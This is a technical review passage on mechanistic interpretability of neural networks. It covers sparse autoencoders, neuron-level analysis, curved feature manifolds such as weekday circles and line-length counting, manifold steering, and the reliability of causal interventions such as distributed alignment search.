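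Dictionaries also leave out part of the activation. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of one of the best SAEs of the time made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers had made the damage look smaller by reporting it on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

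Some of the trouble comes from assuming that features lie along straight lines. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a surface in a language model's activations on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is at the far end. An SAE represented this surface with 23 features, none of which had an automatic label that mentioned rhyme. The labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, the sides of triangles and the boundaries between HTML tags.

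The example is slightly less dramatic than it looks, because 17 of the 23 labels refer to words or fragments containing "or", and a careful reader might have guessed that the group had something to do with spelling. That guess would have been wrong, and the reader would first have needed to know which 23 of the more than 30,000 features belonged together.

A dictionary can also waste capacity on curved surfaces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that an SAE can keep adding features to the same surface and so represent far fewer distinct structures in the data than it has features.

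Goodfire still considers SAEs valuable, and its researchers defend them in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*. They trained an SAE on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. No single feature captured a whole shape, but groups of features could reconstruct it. On this view, researchers still have to find out which features belong together after the SAE has produced its dictionary. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes the related point that superposition explains why feature vectors can be crowded but not why they are arranged as they are, for example why the features for the days of the week form a circle.

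### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, gave up the single global dictionary. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, treats activation space as a collection of overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each cloud k has a centre μₖ and a few directions of its own, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. An activation in that cloud is

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

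where z gives its position relative to the centre. The probability that h belongs to cloud k is proportional to the cloud's overall weight times its density at h. Training adjusts the centres, directions and weights to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 clouds, each with ten directions, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and from Gemma 2 2B.

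One cloud in Llama covered film genres, and its centre made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Moving along one of its directions favoured fantasy and adventure, and moving along another favoured detectives and spies. A narrower cloud held uses of the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and for committees. In this approach, unlike with a global direction, the same displacement can have different meanings in different places.

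Shafran and colleagues tested whether these units carry information that the model uses. In their benchmark, a researcher must isolate a variable and change the model's answer by intervening on it. The scores below are percentages for two variables, the continent of a city and the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

| Model and variable | Principal components | SAE | Gaussian mixture | Supervised search (DAS) |
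|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, option position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, option position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Principal components scored higher than the SAEs in three of these four rows. The mixture scored higher than the SAEs in all four, and for continents it scored slightly higher than DAS, which uses labelled data to search for the right subspace. Using only the centres in Gemma left the continent score unchanged but cut the score for option position from 80 to 39. So the model seems to encode some variables in which region an activation falls in and others in its position within that region.

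Steering moved an activation part of the way towards a centre, (1 − α)h + αμₖ. Its median score was roughly twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Putting the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

In the most quoted comparison, 96% of the mixture's parts were interpretable, weighted by the size of their contributions, against 29% for SAE features. This comparison deserves some caution. The mixture describes an activation with only two parts, a centre and an offset, and students judged the offset by whether it placed the activation among similar texts. SAE features had to meet a stricter standard, counting only if their existing labels fitted the text at hand. The benchmark scores are better evidence for regions.

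### Neurons as the units

Both methods replace the model's own parts with parts that another model has learned. The obvious alternative is the neuron, one unit inside an MLP. In most current models, a neuron computes a single number from two reading directions g and u, then adds that multiple of a fixed vector w to the residual stream:

s = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), then h becomes h + sw.

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs, so g works as a gate. The text determines the size and sign of s but does not change w. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

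Researchers had largely abandoned neurons as a unit of analysis because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds only to French with one that responds to six unrelated phrases. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and this conclusion led to the search for dictionaries.

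In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata had helped find the original example, in which a feature for cars in the image network InceptionV1 seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Researchers thought at the time that later neurons would recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none of them does. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had made sense. After the network was retrained with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of them did.

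For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative values of s separately, as two "poles" of a neuron. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent disorder arose because neurons gradually came to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call those inputs unrelated. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how strong a response must be to count and on what one regards as a single job.

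The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest.

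In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested the older objections. They looked at what a neuron writes as well as what makes it respond. They put this output into words with the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's technique for reading out concepts from intermediate layers, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" in both cases.

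The 1% figure addresses only part of the old objection, because it doesn't measure how often one neuron responds to unrelated texts. It also depends on a lens that expresses vectors as words, which could miss concepts that have no convenient word. But it undermines the inference that a neuron with varied inputs has a muddled output. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons could be used without further training to steer models about as well as trained methods did, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

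### What a dictionary can still offer

Defenders of dictionaries have a good reply, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, set out two months before Cammarata's essay. They want to describe a network as one reads a computer program, with parts whose meaning does not depend on context. A neuron contributes to several features, and which one it serves depends on the rest of the text. The "John" neuron fits this description well. Its output is always the same name, but an account of the model's answer has to distinguish the evangelist from the software, and a dictionary could in principle give each its own feature. (Turner and colleagues concede that even a perfect dictionary would not make the weights readable, because overlapping directions create connections between features that do nothing useful.)

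The number of neurons involved is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count for a single token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues had tested, the share was about 18% once the group included an always-active expert that the original figure had left out. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Even if every neuron has a clear function, nobody can read 286,000 functions as an explanation of one token. However, Arora,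 Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs, so the number of neurons is not by itself a reason to prefer SAEs.

The two sides may partly be describing different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where interference would add too much noise to the computation. Neuron counts support the claim about the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, all of which write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 output vectors for every dimension, the vectors must overlap however clean each neuron is. Cammarata's evidence therefore bears on how the model computes, but most probes and steering vectors operate in the residual stream,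 which remains crowded. A direction there may combine the outputs of many neurons, and knowing what each neuron does would not tell us what the combination means.

### Whose examples does a label describe?

Labels for dictionary features and individual neurons can be unreliable. Labellers usually start from the texts that produce the strongest responses, and a label that fits those texts may not fit others that activate the same feature or neuron. Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75% of the SAE features active on a text had labels with no clear relation to it.

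The error can also make a unit look harder to interpret than it is. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often predicted that the next word would be "boat", but the labelling tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Similarly, an automatic description of the "John" neuron, based on when it activates, does not mention John. *NeuronScope* (2026) adds that using a single description for a neuron with several activation patterns produces vague generalities.

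A label starts to describe the model when it predicts something the labeller has not seen. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This test was lenient because the comparison passages were random and so unlikely to be near misses. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the labels held beyond the examples they were based on, at least for strong responses.

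The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes using stranger material: gibberish, attempts to break a model's safety rules, and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a stricter standard: a label has to predict the model's behaviour better than a person could from the prompt alone.

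## Concepts that lie on curves

An SAE split the surface of rhymes into 23 features because no single direction could represent it. The days of the week are a simpler case of the same problem. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 51.4 degrees further around. A probe in Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative values for the other four days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Tuesday from every other day, and a similar probe works for each of the other days.

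Each day is linearly decodable, but no single direction represents the day of the week. Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto Monday's direction. Along any other line, the projections rise for part of the week and fall for the rest. Locating a day on the circle requires its projections onto two perpendicular directions.

### A test for features with several dimensions

Two unrelated features can be plotted together, so a pair of numbers is not necessarily a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, and dog breeds that each have their own direction would never be active together. A circle meets neither condition. If a point's horizontal coordinate is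 0.62, its vertical coordinate can have only two values, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

Real activations are noisy, so the researchers turned the two conditions into scores. The first is the least information that the two coordinates share under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. The researchers grouped GPT-2's SAE features into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and ranked the clusters by both scores. The circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century, which they had already noticed by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable clusters.

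In Mistral 7B, the weekdays seem to lie on a continuous circle rather than being seven separate points that happen to form a ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a day lay closer to the day before, and "very late" closer to the day after. Chris Olah of Anthropic had suggested a similar test, checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday in a model's representations.

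### What the circle does in arithmetic

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly, so its circles support only the feature reading.

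In Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the activation for each starting day to a point on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced the rest of it with its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the day could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer varied with the point's angle. A circle found through the SAE clusters worked nearly as well, and it also worked two layers earlier, where the fitted probe had no effect.

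So the models can take the starting day from the circle, but this doesn't show how they add to it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by turning around a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses to add repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits decimal addition, not every 12.

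These features are also circles. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 6 lies at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* locates this general-purpose addition in layer 18, where the model reuses it for days, months and other tasks. For ordinary sums, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, was better than a polynomial or the same number of principal components at capturing the information the model used. The mechanism reading is therefore correct for number circles, but the circle of months seems only to supply an input to the addition.

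### Counting characters in a line

A curve is harder to notice when a linear probe already works well. In fixed-width text, such as old emails, a model has to predict where each line will break, although its tokens are not labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe after layer 1 accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters since the last line break (R² = 0.985).

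When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe can still read the count because a straight line can run through such a curve so that readings along it rise steadily. The probe finds that line but doesn't detect the other dimensions, so its success can make the concept look as if it has only one direction.

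The model needs those other dimensions to compare the count i with the line width k. Attention compares vectors by dot products. If i and k each lay on a line, the result would be proportional to i × k. That is 1,800 for a count of 40 on a 45-character line, which is nearly full, and 6,000 for a count of 60 on a 100-character line, which has plenty of room. On a circle, the model can first rotate the count by a fixed angle δ. The dot product is then

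cos(θₖ − θᵢ − δ),

which is largest when the count falls short of the width by a particular amount. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that do this. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, each count lined up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so several heads with different offsets share the work.

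In the next step, a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that do not, because the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace harmed predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. Replacing its contents with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the heads involved also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The "@@" result is unusually good evidence for the mechanism reading because it comes from text unlike the data used to find the curve.

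Gurnee and colleagues had first tried one-dimensional probes, but made little progress until they learned from dictionary features what to look for. Ten features covered the curve, each active over its own range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this tiling and contrasts it with a small group of features that together span the whole space containing a curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position features in open models, though the automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

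### Steering along the curve

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, which takes them off a curve. In the seven-day example, Monday lies at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint between them is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre, while every day lies at distance 1. Its angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its dot products with the seven days range only from −0.22 to 0.20, compared with −0.90 to 1 at Tuesday's own point. If later layers scored the days by these dot products, the scores would not clearly favour any one day.

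Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output was a set of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. They took the square root of each probability, which made straight-line distance a sensible measure of how much two outputs differ.

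The researchers then moved from one answer to another in 50 steps, replacing the activation at each step. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some paths unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer. The correlations in the table are between distances separating activations and distances along the output curve. The departures measure how far steering took the outputs from that curve.

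| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Departure, along curve | Departure, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The design of this comparison favours the curve, because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday while the straight path uses only its two endpoints. Layer 28 is also close to the output, with only four layers after it. Both paths end at the same point, so either could make the model answer "Thursday". The shape of the path matters for intermediate steering strengths and for steering past the fitted range.

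Two other experiments are harder to explain in this way. In the first, the researchers searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without using the activation curve in the search. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight path, though for ages the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. In the second, the prompt listed arbitrary words in the order of a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, so the model had to learn the arrangement from the prompt. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions along one axis of the grid and barely changed their position on the other.

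The failure of straight paths is visible in a model that predicts images. In mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame from the current frame and an action. Its encoder turned each image into 64 numbers, and the activations for different car positions formed a curve that folded back on itself. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Along the straight path, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire describes other straight paths that cross the curve at a different valid position, so the car jumps there instead.

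The paper also reports that distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated these "outputs" from how close an activation lay to the average for each position, which builds in much of the agreement, so the garbled pictures are better evidence.

### When length encodes position

On the circle of weekdays, a longer vector can represent the same day more strongly. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in which length indicates something other than strength. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time into a single running vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30.

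In the smallest networks, a token's direction identified the token and its length gave its position. Suppose the first three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and e(x) is the vector for token x. The sequence b, a, d then becomes

h = e(b) + 0.1e(a) + 0.01e(d).

The network outputs b, the largest part, and subtracts it. This leaves a as the largest part, which the network outputs next, and so on. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. Here e(a) and 0.1e(a) represent the same token at different positions, not a stronger and a weaker "a".

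To test the idea, they changed one or more tokens in the stored vector and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the success rate for three ways of making the change, by the number of entries in the vector.

| Assumed code | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
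| Position as length (onion) | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The onion method worked even on large networks that store positions in separate subspaces, so its success alone does not show which code a network uses. The failure of both linear methods on the small networks is stronger evidence. Ordinary probes, including nonlinear ones, also failed to decode the small networks' sequences, but a probe that removed one token at a time succeeded.

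The code suits only tasks in which the model recalls a sequence in order or in reverse. Csordás and colleagues suspect that a transformer's crowded residual stream could encourage a similar code, but they did not test this.

### What the curves refute

Whether a curve refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends partly on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but nonlinear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. The low dimension matters because any finite set of activations fits into a linear subspace with enough dimensions. Representing 150 character counts in six dimensions of a space with thousands is a substantial restriction.

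Goodfire acknowledges that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry, but reserves the word for the view that a concept is a direction and its intensity is the distance along it. Weekdays and character counts are counterexamples to that view. Goodfire and Engels and colleagues disagree mostly about what "linear" means. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire accepts that steering in a straight line works when a concept lies on one.

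The answer is clearer under Olah's two conditions, addition and scaling. The weekday features come close to meeting both, since Engels and colleagues describe the full structure as a cone, with intensity as the radius of the circle. These features are therefore counterexamples only to the claim that every feature has one dimension. The onion code does violate scaling, but it has so far been found only in small recurrent networks.

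Researchers disagree more about why steering often fails. Wurgaft and colleagues blame the assumption that activation space is flat. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) keeps concepts linear and drops only the assumption that their directions are perpendicular. It argues that this change is enough to explain why steering is unstable from one prompt to the next. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) holds that the evidence overwhelmingly supports approximately linear directions, and attributes failures to steering vectors that also capture other properties of the examples used to make them. These explanations may apply to different concepts. The curves above come mainly from concepts with a known order, such as dates and counts, while steering is often used for traits such as refusal or sycophancy, which Wurgaft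 and colleagues leave for future work.

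## What interventions show about use

The circle of weekdays supported only the feature reading in GPT-2, but in Llama 3 8B it also supported the mechanism reading. The extra evidence came from interventions, in which researchers change an activation while the model runs and check the effect on the output.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Let v be a direction of length 1 and h an activation. Researchers use three basic interventions:

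- **Adding** a multiple of the direction, as in steering: h′ = h + αv.
- **Projecting out** the direction: h′ = h − (v·h)v.
- **Swapping** the component along the direction between two inputs: h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v, where h* is the activation for the other input.

In the three-number example, the dull film had activation (−2, −1, 2), whose projection on the sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) was −2.0. Projecting that direction out gives (−0.8, 0.6, 2), which has a projection of 0. Replacing the original projection with the wonderful film's, 2.6, gives (0.76, 2.68, 2).

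Adding v to the model's representation tests whether v is sufficient to change the verdict. If the model now praises the dull film, adding v is enough, at least at that strength. But the model may normally produce its verdict in another way.

If projecting out v leaves the model unable to tell good reviews from bad ones, the model needed something that lay along v. If nothing changes, the model may have used another copy of the information. Setting the projection to 0 could also damage the model's output for reasons unrelated to sentiment, because 0 may be an abnormal value. For example, every real review might have a projection between 5 and 9. Researchers therefore often substitute the average projection instead.

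Swapping, also known as an interchange intervention or activation patching, uses only values that real inputs produce. Researchers can also predict the particular answer a swap should produce, as in experiments on models of the board game Othello, where the rules determine which moves should become legal. However, the swapped-in component and the rest of the original activation may never occur together in ordinary text.

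All three need further checks for specificity. A random direction should have much less effect, and unrelated answers should stay the same.

A researcher can also search for the direction that makes a swap work. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, starts from a hypothesised algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether a review is favourable. It rotates the activation with an orthogonal matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of Rh with those of Rh*, and rotates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write the objective as

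−Σ log P(y | x, swap),

where y is the answer the algorithm would give if its variable took the value from the other input. Training adjusts R and leaves the model alone. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. With k = 1, DAS amounts to learning the v in the swap formula.

### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used all three interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are very small by current standards. They used five methods to fit a sentiment direction to made-up reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

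They then swapped the component along each direction between positive and negative texts in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of cases in which the swap reversed the model's preference, at the best layer for each method. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

| Direction | Made-up reviews | Real reviews |
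|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Centres of two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The random direction did almost nothing, so the effect was specific to the fitted directions. But most of the fitted directions worked far less well on real reviews. DAS had the smallest drop, perhaps because it found a better sentiment direction. However, Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and push activations outside their normal range.

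The test of whether the direction was necessary used a larger Pythia model and real reviews that the model had classified correctly. Projecting out the DAS direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Projecting out random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The model therefore relied heavily on the DAS direction but could still classify some reviews without it.

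Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it at every token. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have been using them to store a summary of the preceding words. In stories about one character who loves parties and another who hates them, swapping information at the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, and swapping it at the words before the commas weakened it by 38%. When the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement, swapping information at the full stops had a slightly larger effect than swapping it at the statements themselves.

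The direction also responds to context. In "Don't doubt it", the activation for "doubt" starts negative and becomes positive in later layers. This happened in 96% of 27 similar examples with the direction found by clustering. A direction that only marked words as good or bad would not change sign in this way.

It is less clear that there is only one sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues suspected that theirs might be the main component of several directions for different tasks. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is sentiment, then x + y represents positive words and x − y negative ones. But one can equally derive x and y from the positive and negative directions, so the experiments don't determine which pair is basic.

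*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the way a text uses sentiment changes the model's representation beyond a shared direction. It uses pairs of texts that describe the same event, and varies both whether the sentiment is positive or negative and how the text uses it. If usage does change the representation, an intervention along the shared direction could work on average and still miss part of what the model represents.

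### A detour through a dormant pathway

A swap can also produce the right answer by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input x. The network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), then outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is zero for every input, so the network normally gets its answer from the third.

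Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in a component from a run on 5. Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives an output of 5, although this direction doesn't involve the third number. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first number to change the second number, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected and the second number's direction dormant.

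Real models have many disconnected directions. Each MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons that write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in unfinished sentences where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The model should complete these sentences with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass later heads information about which position to avoid, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

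The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this position signal in two places, then swapped it between sentences that mention the names in opposite orders. Removing 100% of the model's log-odds advantage for the correct name would make the two names equally likely.

| Swapped component | Advantage removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
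| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the advantage. This result is hard to explain if the direction carries the position signal on ordinary text.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers hardly counts as a discovery. They add that the other measure, the share of the log-odds removed, can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of its log-odds advantage. But GPT-2 usually favors the right name much more strongly than that. Its average odds were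 about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log-odds would lower them to about 6 to 1, a substantial shift even though the right name remains more likely. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the test in the table's third row, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and repeats the swap. In the tiny network, the third number is the obviously correct direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject a good direction. The output falls because the remaining vector is shorter than the length of 1 that the swap formula requires. Rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output back to 5, which removes the objection, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen it.

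The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The example therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues describe its labels as artificial, because rotating the hidden numbers can swap the two directions' roles.

Their second experiment, on factual recall, has a clearer weakness because they fitted a direction to one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the other input's answer, and that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

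Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because the direction's ability to change behaviour is a real fact about the network. This is true, but the mechanism reading concerns the computation that the model performs on ordinary text, and the whole-layer swap suggests that the MLP direction plays little part in it. The two groups agree about the residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, intervening on a single direction there flipped 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the MLP. They traced much of the signal to the attention part of layer 8, but no single head could carry it.

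Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models that ordinary test prompts did not activate. When these pathways were visible in the activity of individual units, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a gender task depended mainly on them. DAS often succeeded even when the researchers kept it away from the directions that the model really used. The results show that optimisation tends to find such pathways when they are present, but not how common they are in unmodified models.

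Liu and Chen could usually detect these false successes by looking for units active outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) recommends reporting how far an intervention moves activations from natural ones and repeating the intervention in other contexts, because a change that seems harmless on one set of prompts can alter behaviour on another.

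### When the mapping does the work

DAS uses only rotations, so it can find a variable only if a linear subspace contains it. Curved mappings could find variables that the model stores in other ways. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, the method becomes uninformative, because any algorithm for a task can then be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it.

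Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activation.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and map it to an activation that makes the network output that answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network is used only to produce the output.

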